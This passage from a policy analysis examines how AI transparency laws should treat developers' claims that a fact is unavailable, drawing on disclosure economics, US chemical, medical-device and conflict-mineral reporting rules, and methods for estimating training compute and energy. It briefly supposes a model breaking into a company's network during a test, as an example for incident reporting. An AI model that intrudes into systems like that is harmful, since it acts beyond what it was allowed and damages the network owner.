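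The model also assumes that disclosure is free, but disclosing a list of training data may lead to a copyright lawsuit. Jiang considers a version where disclosure has a cost, c, and everyone knows that the seller has the information. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the cutoff t solves t − c = t/2, so it is 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the 20 percent of sellers with the lowest values would stay silent, even though everyone knows they have the information. If an AI law granted waivers without checking them, a developer with this motive would rather claim ignorance than justify a redaction.

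Other differences make concealment less likely than in the model. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with his customers again, to create the strongest case for hiding bad news. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and have reputations to protect. Managers also announce bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits.

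A developer that falsely answers "not known" also takes a greater risk than one that stays silent, as in these models, because the answer is a written lie and could violate the state bans on false statements if it concerns catastrophic risk.

### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In the model, readers draw the correct inference from every claim of ignorance. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a laboratory game to test whether real people do this. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed. Because the senders always had the information, unravelling theory predicts that they would reveal nearly all of it.

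Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. How much senders withheld depended on how they thought receivers would react, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

If readers are even mildly credulous, many more developers will conceal their refusal scores. At p = 0.9, a fully rational reader assumes a score of 0.24 when a developer claims not to know. If readers instead assumed 0.4, every developer that knew its score was below 0.4 would conceal it. There would be 36 false claims per 100 developers instead of 22, and 78 percent of all claims would be false.

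A regulatory filing differs from a laboratory game because professionals read it and far more is at stake. But readers of AI disclosures have a harder task in one respect, because some claims not to know are honest. A journalist or customer who reads a few transparency reports will rarely learn whether a "not known" was true, so she gets almost none of the feedback that Jin and colleagues' receivers needed. An official who reads every filing and investigates some of them gets that feedback. This is a good reason to have officials judge the claims, rather than publishing them and leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

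### The incentive not to find out

In practice, developers often decide whether to find out their scores, and disclosure rules affect that decision. The analysis so far has covered only developers that do not know their scores because of bad luck.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will always test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if disclosure is mandatory. They called this a paradox. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller ran the test and disliked the result, so the seller tests and discloses to remove that suspicion. When the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, and buyers trust them to obey, buyers take silence to mean that there was no test. They then assume average quality, so a seller can safely leave its product untested.

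For the refusal scores, with an unchecked waiver and p = 0.9, readers assume that an untested model scores 0.24. A developer that tests can report a good score and hide a bad one, so readers credit its model with 0.53 on average. The developer would pay up to the difference, 0.29, for the test.

Now suppose officials catch every false claim. Readers can then believe a developer that says it does not know its score, so they assume 0.5. A developer that tests must report the result, which also averages 0.5, so it gains nothing from testing and will not pay for even a cheap test. If its engineers privately expect a score of 0.3, it does better by making sure nobody runs the test.

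Catching liars therefore makes real ignorance more attractive. A waiver that requires only honesty would work well for a fact that some developers lack by accident, but it would reward developers for not investigating when they have to look for the fact themselves.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a fuller model in which each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. A test still has some value to the firm when disclosure is mandatory, because knowing the risk helps it set a better price. But that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

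In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory disclosure still has two advantages. Consumers learn about the dangers that firms discover, and they no longer think too badly of firms that honestly do not know. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and so to more good news, but firms hide the bad news. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either rule can be better overall, but they found no simple way to describe when each one is.

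Their case for voluntary disclosure is weak for frontier AI. Voluntary disclosure helps consumers hear more good news and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided, but a law about catastrophic risk exists mainly to bring out bad news. Their warning about testing, however, may be even more serious for AI. They assume that a firm cannot make its product safer after learning the result, whereas a developer that finds its model too helpful with viruses can add safeguards before releasing it, a chance it loses if it never runs the test.

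In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) had earlier taken a more favorable view of mandatory disclosure by sellers, arguing that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information. In the refusal example, a developer would pay up to 0.29 for a test even if the result changed only what readers think of its model. That spending would be wasteful. Shavell distinguished this kind of information, which he called "mere foreknowledge", from information that can raise an asset's value. A test that leads to better safeguards provides the second kind, so society should want more such tests.

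A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, notes that research favoring mandatory disclosure assumed sellers and buyers start out equally informed. If sellers already know more about their assets before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. Frontier developers probably have this kind of prior knowledge. Their staff use a model before its release and have tested its predecessors, so they often have some idea of what a test would show. Polinsky and Shavell note that when firms have such hunches, consumers should take the absence of a test as a sign of above-average danger. An official should therefore worry more when a developer says it did not test for something than when it says nobody could know.

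Liability could in principle remove the motive for staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if firms must pay for all the harm they cause. Consumers who know they will be compensated do not care about the risk, so the firm has no reason to hide it. The firm also wants to know the risk because it will have to pay for the harm. But a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to investigate the worst dangers.

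### Requiring the test as well as the result

The best way to deal with chosen ignorance is to require developers to run the test. A developer that has to measure its refusal score cannot avoid a bad result by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, it should also require them to disclose what they learn.

Requiring a test also makes the official's job easier. Finding out what a company knows may take subpoenas and testimony under oath, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors could not do it at all. Checking whether the company ran the test is much simpler, since a test normally leaves a plan, a bill and a set of results.

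Regulators have to know which tests to require, though. In Polinsky and Shavell's examples from American product rules, bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they do not have to measure whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI law could easily have similar gaps, for example if it required a written biology exam but no laboratory trial. Legislators should probably let an agency update the list of tests, because AI models change much faster than these products.

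Developers should not design the required tests alone. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that sellers who choose how to test their own products are likely to use simple pass/fail tests. A developer could set the pass mark at a 60 percent refusal rate and report only that its model passed, so a law should require the score. Developers may also try many versions and report the most flattering. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that make predictions such as who will repay a loan, found that this practice could go undetected even in an audit of code and data unless the developer had registered its plan in advance.

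SB 53 and RAISE only partly address this problem, because a large developer chooses which assessments to promise in its own framework. If it fears the result of a test, it can leave the test out.

For facts that do not come from tests, such as a dataset's license, the equivalent is a duty to keep records, so that a developer cannot benefit from forgetting those facts.

Once a law requires a test or a record, almost every developer should have the fact, and the case for a waiver becomes much weaker. At p = 0.99, an unchecked waiver would protect nine developers hiding the fact for every honest one. A legislature could reasonably refuse any waiver for that item or demand very strong proof. At p = 0.5, about 71 percent of unchecked claims would be honest, so refusing every claim would mostly punish honest developers.

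A legislature cannot name a test or a record for every fact it might want. For the remaining facts, the law needs to impose a general duty on developers to look before they claim not to know, so that a developer cannot qualify for the waiver just by never having asked.

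## How far a developer must search before a fact counts as unavailable

A law that requires developers to look for a fact before claiming not to know it must specify how hard they have to look. Three American reporting rules set different standards. Chemical companies must report what a similar company would know, and medical device makers must report what they could learn by asking or testing. Companies whose products contain certain minerals must search in stages, and for a few years they could report that the search had failed.

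### What a similar chemical company would know

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order companies to report on the chemicals they make or import. An October 2023 rule covers PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in water-resistant coatings, wiring and many other products. Any company that made or imported a PFAS between 2011 and 2022 must report, for each year, how much it handled, what the chemical was for, how many workers were exposed and how it disposed of the waste.

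The current text, in eCFR's *What information to report*, limits required reporting to information "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" the company. EPA (2023) explained that this covers everything in the company's possession or control, and also whatever "a reasonable person similarly situated might be expected to possess, control, or know".

Comparing a company with similar companies keeps it from benefiting from unusually bad records. If most glove importers keep the safety sheets for their coatings, an importer that threw its sheets away cannot easily claim that the information in them was unavailable. The comparison also protects small companies, because EPA would compare a small importer with other small importers, not with a large chemical company.

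EPA expects a reasonable inquiry across the whole organization, so a fact that only a laboratory technician knows still counts as available. An older EPA rule, *Report of readily obtainable information for subparts* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is much more lenient. Companies only have to report what is "readily obtainable by management and supervisory employees", and "extensive file searches are not required". Under that standard, an AI developer could claim not to know which websites it had crawled as long as only its engineers knew.

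The inquiry may also extend to phone calls or emails to suppliers and customers. But according to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Section 8(a)(7) Rule* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, a company does not have to send its customers a new survey or test its packaging for PFAS. The standard therefore covers what a company could find by reading and asking, and mostly does not require it to produce new information.

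A company that has searched and still has no basis for an estimate may answer "Not Known or Reasonably Ascertainable". EPA places two restrictions on this answer that an AI law could copy. The company may not give it for production volumes, presumably because any manufacturer can estimate how much it made. The company also may not keep the answer confidential. Training compute is a natural counterpart to production volume, and the EU's Model Documentation Form already treats it the same way.

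### A supplier that tells only the regulator

Chemical suppliers often refuse to tell customers exactly what is in a product. EPA has a joint submission procedure for this. The importer files a generic description of the chemical and uses EPA's reporting tool to ask the supplier to send the exact identity to the agency. According to eCFR, the importer must include the supplier's contact details, the trade name and a copy of the request. EPA can then combine the two filings without revealing the chemical's identity to the importer.

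EPA says that an importer that knows, or could reasonably find out, that a product contains a PFAS must report it even if the supplier will not say which one. If the importer cannot identify anyone who knows which PFAS it is, it must still give as much detail as it has.

AI regulators could use the same procedure for several of the gaps described in earlier sections. A cloud provider could send its meter readings directly to the regulator, so the developer would not have to hold another company's confidential data. A data broker that promised its suppliers secrecy might be willing to name them to an official, though not to a customer. The procedure requires an office that can receive confidential information. The European Union has the AI Office, but California would have to name one for its transparency reports.

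The weakness is that the supplier may not answer. A supplier with no legal duty to report loses little by ignoring the request, unless the law lets the regulator demand the information. Even when the supplier answers, only officials learn the fact. That is enough when officials need it to judge a danger, but it doesn't help an author who wants to know whether a developer copied her books.

### The PFAS rule since 2023

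Nobody knows yet how well the standard works for PFAS, because reporting has not begun. EPA has postponed the start several times, at first because its reporting software was not ready. The latest postponement, EPA (2026), moves the start to 31 January 2027 or 60 days after planned amendments take effect, whichever is sooner. National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, from November 2026, reports that the amendments are still not final and that another delay is increasingly likely. But EPA has used the same standard in its general chemical reporting since 2011.

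EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025) proposes amendments that would exempt imported finished goods, mixtures with less than 0.1 percent PFAS, and several kinds of by-products and impurities from the rule, without changing the search standard. EPA describes these as the activities that companies are "least likely to know or reasonably ascertain".

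EPA bases its argument on the cost of searches that find nothing. It had assumed that 90 percent of the small companies importing finished goods would search their records and find nothing to report. It estimates that the exemptions would save $786 million to $843 million, about nine-tenths of it for small businesses. These are forecasts, but EPA is right that a search duty burdens every company that has to search, including those with nothing to disclose.

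This is less of a problem for frontier AI. The laws cover few developers, and each knows that it trained a model. The argument is stronger for the many companies that only build on someone else's model, and a law could reasonably require them to disclose little more than the name of that model.

EPA expects to learn about PFAS in finished goods from the companies that make the chemicals, which must report how their customers use them. But a foreign manufacturer that exports only finished goods has no duty to report. If a factory abroad coats a jacket with a chemical made abroad, exempting the importer may leave nobody to report the chemical. An AI law should excuse a developer because the upstream developer knows more only if the upstream developer has to report.

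### What a device maker could learn by asking or testing

The rule for medical devices goes further by treating some facts as known before anyone has discovered them. Suppose a hospital tells a manufacturer that one of its pumps gave a patient too much morphine. If the pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer has 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 30 days begin once any employee has information suggesting that the event is reportable, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers*.

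A medical device manufacturer's report must contain everything "reasonably known" to the manufacturer. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* defines this to include information the company already has, can get by contacting the hospital or whoever else first reported the event, or can obtain "by analysis, testing, or other evaluation of the device". The manufacturer must also fill gaps in the hospital's report and investigate the cause of the event. If it learns a missing fact later, it must send a supplement.

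A manufacturer therefore cannot say that it does not know why the pump failed if it has the pump but has not tested it. This removes much of the reward for staying ignorant, since skipping the test no longer makes the result legally unknown.

The word "reasonably" is the definition's only possible limit on the cost of testing. That is tolerable for a pump, because the manufacturer has one event to explain and a manageable number of parts that could have caused it. But there is always another task to try on a frontier model, so a literal copy of the device rule would treat the model's success rate at every conceivable task as already known. It would treat the result of the $1.9 million trial of novices in a biology laboratory the same way.

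The device rule suits AI incident reports much better. Suppose a model breaks into a company's network during a test. The developer can read its logs, ask the company what it saw, and run the model again in the same setting. These inquiries concern one event, and only the developer can carry out most of them. It could send the results as an amendment to its first report.

### The search for conflict minerals

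The best evidence on what happens after companies search comes from a rule about tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have paid for weapons by taxing and selling these minerals. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies disclose whether the minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbors. The law only requires a company to report what it found. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that it does not punish a company whose purchases supported an armed group.

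The SEC's 2012 conflict minerals rule divides the search into stages. A company that needs one of these minerals for its products must first make a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", which usually means asking its suppliers. If the answers give it reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighboring country, and not from scrap, it must do due diligence, a deeper investigation of the supply chain that follows a recognized framework. The company then tries to find out whether the minerals financed or benefited armed groups, and files a "Conflict Minerals Report" (Cooley, 2024).

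The staging is sensible because the easier inquiry comes first and its result determines which companies must do the harder one. A company that buys all its tin from a recycler can stop after the first.

The SEC knew that many companies would be unable to trace their minerals at first, so it let them describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" for the first two reporting years, or four for smaller companies. A company that used this label had to say what it was doing to improve its search, but it did not need an independent audit. After that period, a company that still could not trace its minerals was supposed to get the audit and state that its products had "not been found" to be conflict free.

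That never fully happened. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to make this statement violated the First Amendment, and SEC staff then stopped requiring the labels and most of the audits. The rest of the rule remains in force, and companies had to file by 1 June this year. But Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that the SEC still offers relief from enforcement for some of the due diligence provisions.

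### How many companies could not find the answer

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, regularly reviewed a random sample of the filings until its mandate ended in 2024. GAO (2016) reported that in 2015, 79 percent of filers did due diligence, and 67 percent of those, or about half of all filers, could not confirm where their minerals came from. Congress cared most about whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and about 97 percent of the companies that did due diligence could not tell.

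Companies got better at the early stage. The trade press article *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance* reports that the share unable to determine origin fell from 67 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2018, apparently counting answers from the initial inquiry. The deeper search improved much less:

| Filings made in | Companies that did due diligence but could not determine or confirm origin |
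|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2018 | 61% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

The 2022 figure comes from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on that year's filings, and the 2023 figure from its October 2024 report of the same name. The dip in 2022 may not reflect a real change, since GAO's estimates for that year have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Selection also explains part of the pattern, because companies that trace their minerals to Australia in the first inquiry never reach due diligence, so the second group always contains the harder cases.

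In 2018, 94 percent of these companies that had to do due diligence reported doing it. They failed mainly because the information was hard to get from their position in the supply chain. GAO names smuggling as an obstacle, and its earlier report mentions the difficulty of reaching suppliers. A phone company may be many purchases away from the mine, and a smelter melts ore from different mines together.

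Some companies probably did not try very hard. GAO found that some filed incomplete reports, or none, because they expected no action from the SEC. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, though mergers and changes in products could account for some of that. No one can therefore say how many companies would have found the answer if the SEC had enforced the rule. The expiry of the "undeterminable" category also does not show whether a deadline works, because the court removed the main consequence of missing it.

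### When most filers give the same excuse

An excuse that half of all filers use does not help an official find the careless ones. If 25 of 40 developers say they cannot identify the websites they crawled, the official would have to investigate all 25 to learn which were careless, and would probably find that most had run into the same obstacle.

A regulator would do better to address whatever makes the information unavailable. Many companies in GAO's reviews relied on shared audits of smelters and refiners. There are far fewer smelters than companies that buy metal, so one good audit can serve hundreds of customers. In AI, too, a few sources account for much of the missing information. A few cloud providers hold the energy readings for many models, and Jewitt and colleagues found that a small share of unlicensed datasets causes most of the licensing gaps. A regulator could make dozens of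 waivers unnecessary by writing to one cloud provider, or by investigating one popular dataset and publishing the result.

An AI law could require the regulator to review any item for which, say, more than a third of developers claim a waiver. The regulator could then get the fact from the source those developers share, rewrite the item to ask for something developers do have, or drop it. Until the review is finished, the regulator should keep granting waivers to developers that searched properly, because refusing them all on account of their number would punish companies for a fault in the form.

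The high numbers do not justify abolishing the search. The early inquiry evidently improved over the years, probably because suppliers got used to the question and the industry developed standard surveys. If the SEC had excused everyone in 2014, suppliers would have had little reason to prepare answers.

### A search duty for AI developers

The three rules differ most in how they treat facts that the company does not have yet.

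| | PFAS | Medical devices | Conflict minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" | "reasonably known" | "reasonable country of origin inquiry", then due diligence |
| Whom to ask | The whole organization; suppliers and customers where reasonable | The hospital or other person who reported the event | Suppliers, and through them smelters |
| New tests | Not of packaging | Yes | Not normally |
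| If the search fails | "Not Known or Reasonably Ascertainable" | Explain the gap; supplement later | Report the due diligence; "undeterminable" at first |

The chemical standard is the best starting point for AI, but the device rule's duty to test should be added for facts about the model itself. A developer would have to take up to four steps, starting with the least burdensome, and could stop once it had the fact.

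A developer would start with its own records, including contracts, invoices, code and computer logs, and with public documents such as the paper that describes a dataset. This search should be thorough. A developer can have its own models read ten years of email, so having too many files is a weak excuse. Because the standard compares a developer with similar companies, it would rise automatically as such searches become cheaper.

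Next, the developer would ask its affiliates and the people who did the work, including contractors. Asking affiliates closes the gap that the EU's Form leaves for readings held by a parent company. The developer would also at least email former employees, because an engineer who chose a dataset in 2023 may still remember where it came from, even though she may now work for a competitor.

If an outsider has the fact, the developer would request it in writing, as Rule 409 requires. The letter should name the exact fact and offer to let the outsider tell only the regulator. The developer should also leave enough time for an answer. For any fact the developer knew it would need, the law could require it to send the letter at least 30 days before the model's release.

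Finally, the developer would have to test its model or examine its data if that could establish the fact at a proportionate cost.

EPA warns that the necessary steps vary from case to case. With a fixed list, developers could send every supplier the same form letter, record that none replied and call the search complete. The four steps should therefore be a minimum, and an official should still be able to ask whether a similar developer would have found the fact some other way. For example, if five competitors got their energy readings from a cloud provider by requiring them in their contracts, a sixth developer that only sent the same provider a letter did not search well enough.

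### What a proportionate cost is

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which bought 40 million documents from a secretive broker, has traced all but 16 million of them. A law requires the developer to report how many of its training documents explain how to grow dangerous viruses. The developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and spent $150 million training the model. The prices below are invented but plausible.

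| Search | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read contracts and emails; ask the data team | $4,000 | Nothing useful |
| Write to the broker | $1,000 | The broker refuses |
| Have a language model read all 16 million documents | $10,000 | It flags 20,000 |
| Have biologists read 1,000 of the flagged documents, chosen at random | $20,000 | 300 are real instructions, so the flagged set has about 6,000 |
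| Have biologists read the other 19,000 | $380,000 | An exact count of the flagged set |
| Have biologists read everything else | About $320 million | Also finds what the language model missed |

Given the sampling error, the true number in the flagged set is probably between 5,400 and 6,600. With little work, the developer can also hide 200 known instructions among the documents and count how many the language model flags, to estimate the share it misses.

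The limit could be set as a share of the developer's revenue or of its training budget. At 0.1 percent of revenue, this developer would have to spend up to $2 million, which covers every search except the last. At 1 percent of the training budget, it would have to spend up to $1.5 million, which covers the same searches. Both limits are easy to calculate, but both would require the developer to spend $380,000 to replace a good range with an exact count, and learning that the number was 5,800 would probably not change what anyone does.

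Percentages can also be too lenient. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a limit of 0.1 percent of revenue is $500,000, which would excuse it from the $1.9 million biology trial. Basing the limit on the training budget is even worse for a company that adapts an upstream model. The company might spend only $2 million on training, so a 1 percent limit would be $20,000, although the resulting model could be just as dangerous as the original.

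The value of the fact is a better measure. A search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by the value of the answer. For a safety fact, that value depends on how likely the answer is to change a decision and how much harm the change would prevent. Suppose a trial has a 25 percent chance of leading to better safeguards, and the safeguards would cut the risk of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The trial is worth 0.25 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $2.5 million, which is more than its $1.9 million price. In the document example, the first $35,000 buys an answer good enough to act on, and spending another $380,000 adds almost no value.

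Nobody can verify such guesses. If the chance of better safeguards were 10 percent, the same trial would be worth only $1 million, and a developer that did not want to run it would choose the lower number. The regulator should therefore judge the value of each item in advance. For a routine item, such as the date of an old dataset, the developer could stop after asking its staff and suppliers. For an item about serious danger, it would also have to run tests, up to a spending limit that the regulator publishes.

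A developer's resources should still affect how far it must search for routine items, because a search that takes a large company an afternoon could take a small one a month. Resources should matter much less for information about dangers, because the harm to a victim is the same whatever the developer's size. A small developer that cannot afford a test for a danger can share the cost with others or restrict the model until someone has run the test.

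### Ignorance that the developer caused

A search duty covers only what the developer does once it needs the fact. A developer that deleted its logs in March could still satisfy the duty by searching diligently for them in June. The law therefore also needs a test of why the fact is missing, which Rule 409 lacks.

For the chemical rule, EPA gives as an example of truly unavailable information a record that no longer exists because the period for keeping it has lapsed. This implies that a company that destroyed the record too soon has a weaker claim. An AI law should explicitly bar a developer from claiming a waiver for a fact it lacks because of its own act or omission, if it could have foreseen at the time that it would have to report the fact.

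Whether a developer could have foreseen the duty to report records when it deleted them is a better test than why it deleted them. An official could rarely prove that a developer deleted logs to avoid reporting them, because companies also delete files to save money, but she can easily compare the date of the deletion with the date of the law. The test also keeps the exemption for records that a developer deleted before anyone had proposed the duty.

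The law can remove most of the doubt about logs by setting a retention period. SB 53 sets a five-year period for unredacted documents, which would also suit the records behind each required item. Where a developer has to delete personal data sooner, it could keep totals instead.

A secrecy clause that forbids a developer to reveal a fact it has falls under the redaction rules. But if a clause lets a supplier withhold a fact from the developer, the developer does not know it, though it agreed to this when it signed the contract. The law should disregard such a clause in any contract signed or renewed after the reporting duty took effect. Developers would then have a reason to insist on an exception for regulators, and suppliers would soon get used to the request.

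A small developer may lack the bargaining power to insist on an exception. If the only cloud provider with enough chips refuses to share its readings, the developer is not meaningfully responsible for lacking them. It should keep the waiver if it asked for the exception before signing and no comparable supplier would have agreed to one. A developer that chose a secretive broker when many open ones were available would not qualify on this basis.

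EPA accepts that a company that has changed hands may lack older records, and it does not require information that the present owner cannot reasonably ascertain. That is fair for a rule that reaches back to 2011. But a developer that buys a start-up today can make the training records part of the purchase, so missing records should count against it unless the start-up had already lost them.

Skipped tests are the hardest case because a developer skips nearly every test that anyone could imagine. A developer should be barred from claiming that a skipped test's results are unavailable only if the test was on the regulator's list, the developer had promised it in its own framework, or similar developers normally run it. Lack of time should not excuse skipping a test that the developer could have begun earlier. But a trial that would have delayed the release by a year usually calls for a later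 deadline for reporting the results instead.

Refusing the waiver will not bring back the logs, and a developer that expects a fine for admitting the deletion may invent a number instead. The penalty for admitting that information is missing should therefore be clearly lower than the penalty for a false answer, and the developer should still have to report whatever it can reconstruct.

Federal courts treat lost evidence similarly. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses irreplaceable electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them for a lawsuit, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may presume that the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. An AI regulator could likewise impose a modest fine on a developer that carelessly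 lost the results of a safety test, and treat the model as having failed the test if the developer destroyed the results on purpose.

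## Using estimates in place of missing facts

A developer that searches for a number and cannot find it can often calculate a rough one from facts it has. A law should usually require the developer to report a best estimate, meaning the most accurate figure or range it can support, along with its method and sources.

If a developer leaves a number blank, other people tend to supply one. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and he may have meant money rather than energy. An estimate published later that year combined his ratio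 with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the result and only 5 urged caution. OpenAI knew its own chips and traffic, so even a rough range from the company would have been better than this estimate.

An estimate can also mislead if readers lose track of what it covers. In 2019, researchers estimated that an automated search for a better model design, which takes an unusually large amount of computation, would emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. Journalists took this as the footprint of training any AI model, though it was far too high for most models of the time. The figure is also too low for some recent models. Luccioni and colleagues note that Meta reported emissions more than 40 times as high for its Llama 3 models.

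To be usable, an estimate needs a range, a method, sources and a date. Readers need the range to judge which conclusions the number can support, and the method and sources to redo the calculation if they have better information. They need the date because developers often keep training a model after release, and because a figure based on the plan for a training run can differ from one based on the finished run.

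### Two ways to calculate training compute

Suppose a developer never counted the operations it used to train a model, but it knows the size of the model and of the training data. The model has 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters, the adjustable numbers that take part in processing each token. The developer trained it on 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) tokens. The usual approximation is

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

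The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The developer has to use active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If this model had 2 trillion total parameters and the developer used that number in the formula, the estimate would be 3.6 × 10^26, five times too high.

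The developer can also start from its hardware. It rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer assumes that they achieved 40 percent of this maximum, a share that engineers call utilization:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first result is about 16 percent higher than the second. The number of chips and the dates come from invoices, so the gap most likely comes from utilization, which the developer guessed. The two results would agree if utilization were 46 percent. The true figure was probably a little higher, because the first formula leaves out some arithmetic and the chips repeated work after crashes. The developer could reasonably report 7.2 × 10^25, with a range from 6.2 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25. The top of that range assumes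 50 percent utilization.

A developer can estimate training compute from either its token counts or its invoices, so if it has lost one, it could use the other. A single missing fact will therefore seldom justify leaving training compute blank.

### Energy use without a meter reading

The same invoices give a rough figure for energy. Suppose each chip, together with its share of the rest of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the computers used

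20,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,160 hours = 60,480 MWh.

The building also needs electricity for cooling and other overhead. Engineers express this as the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. If the cloud provider will not disclose its ratio, and the developer knows only that it lies between 1.1 and 1.5, the building's total use is between 66,500 and 90,700 MWh, or about 79,000 MWh, give or take 15 percent. The missing ratio makes the answer less exact but does not justify leaving it blank or entering the "N/A" that the EU's Model Documentation Form sometimes allows.

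The developer needs a reason for choosing that range. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert and Herbrich, 2024) reports that data centers averaged 1.58 worldwide in 2023 and 1.6 in the EU, both above the top of the range. A developer that knows its chips were in a new building designed for AI could defend the lower numbers, because such buildings are usually more efficient. If it knew nothing about the building, the average would be a better central figure, and the total would be about 95,600 MWh.

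The 1.4-kilowatt figure also needs a source. If it is the manufacturer's maximum, the result is an upper limit, because chips rarely draw that much for long. Readings from the chips' own sensors give an underestimate, because they leave out most of the server.

Ebert and Herbrich want the law to give measurements priority over estimates. They expect that the largest developers already measure their power use, because it is a major cost, and they worry that these companies will report estimates to keep the real figures secret. Measurement seems feasible, since 66 percent of data centers in a 2023 industry survey could track power at least for each rack, a cabinet of servers. But smaller companies that rent computers often cannot get such data from their providers. Germany already requires data centers to tell customers each year how much energy those customers used, and a similar duty elsewhere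 would make many of these estimates unnecessary.

### The European Commission's rules for estimating compute

The EU has guidance on estimating training compute because its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties.

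The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute, one based on the model's design and one based on its hardware. A developer may use either, or any other method, if in its best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. The Commission also expects the developer to document its assumptions, its method and the uncertainty.

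The 30 percent applies to the reported number. If the developer reports 7.2 × 10^25, the true figure should lie between 5.0 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^25. The hardware result of 6.2 × 10^25 is well within these limits, so the developer could report either result.

Developers have to make their first estimate of training compute before the main training run starts. The Commission reasons that they can predict the total because they reserve chips in advance. A developer whose estimate reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains any approximations the developer made where it lacked precise information. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use.

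The guidelines also specify what to count. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating private synthetic data, including any samples the developer threw away. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments whose results the developer discarded.

These definitions can matter more than a 30 percent error. Suppose 5 trillion of the example's 30 trillion tokens were private synthetic data, and the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens it generated. It would have generated 50 trillion tokens. At about two operations per active parameter per token, a model of the same size would have used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate them, more than half as much as the training itself. Developers may well have no record of the samples they discarded, but they could estimate the number by running the generator again on a small scale and measuring what share passes their filter.

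The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### A default for upstream models of unknown compute

The European Commission treats a company that modifies an upstream model as the developer of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The upstream developer may never have shared how much compute it used, so the Commission's guidelines provide a substitute number for companies that can't get or estimate the real one.

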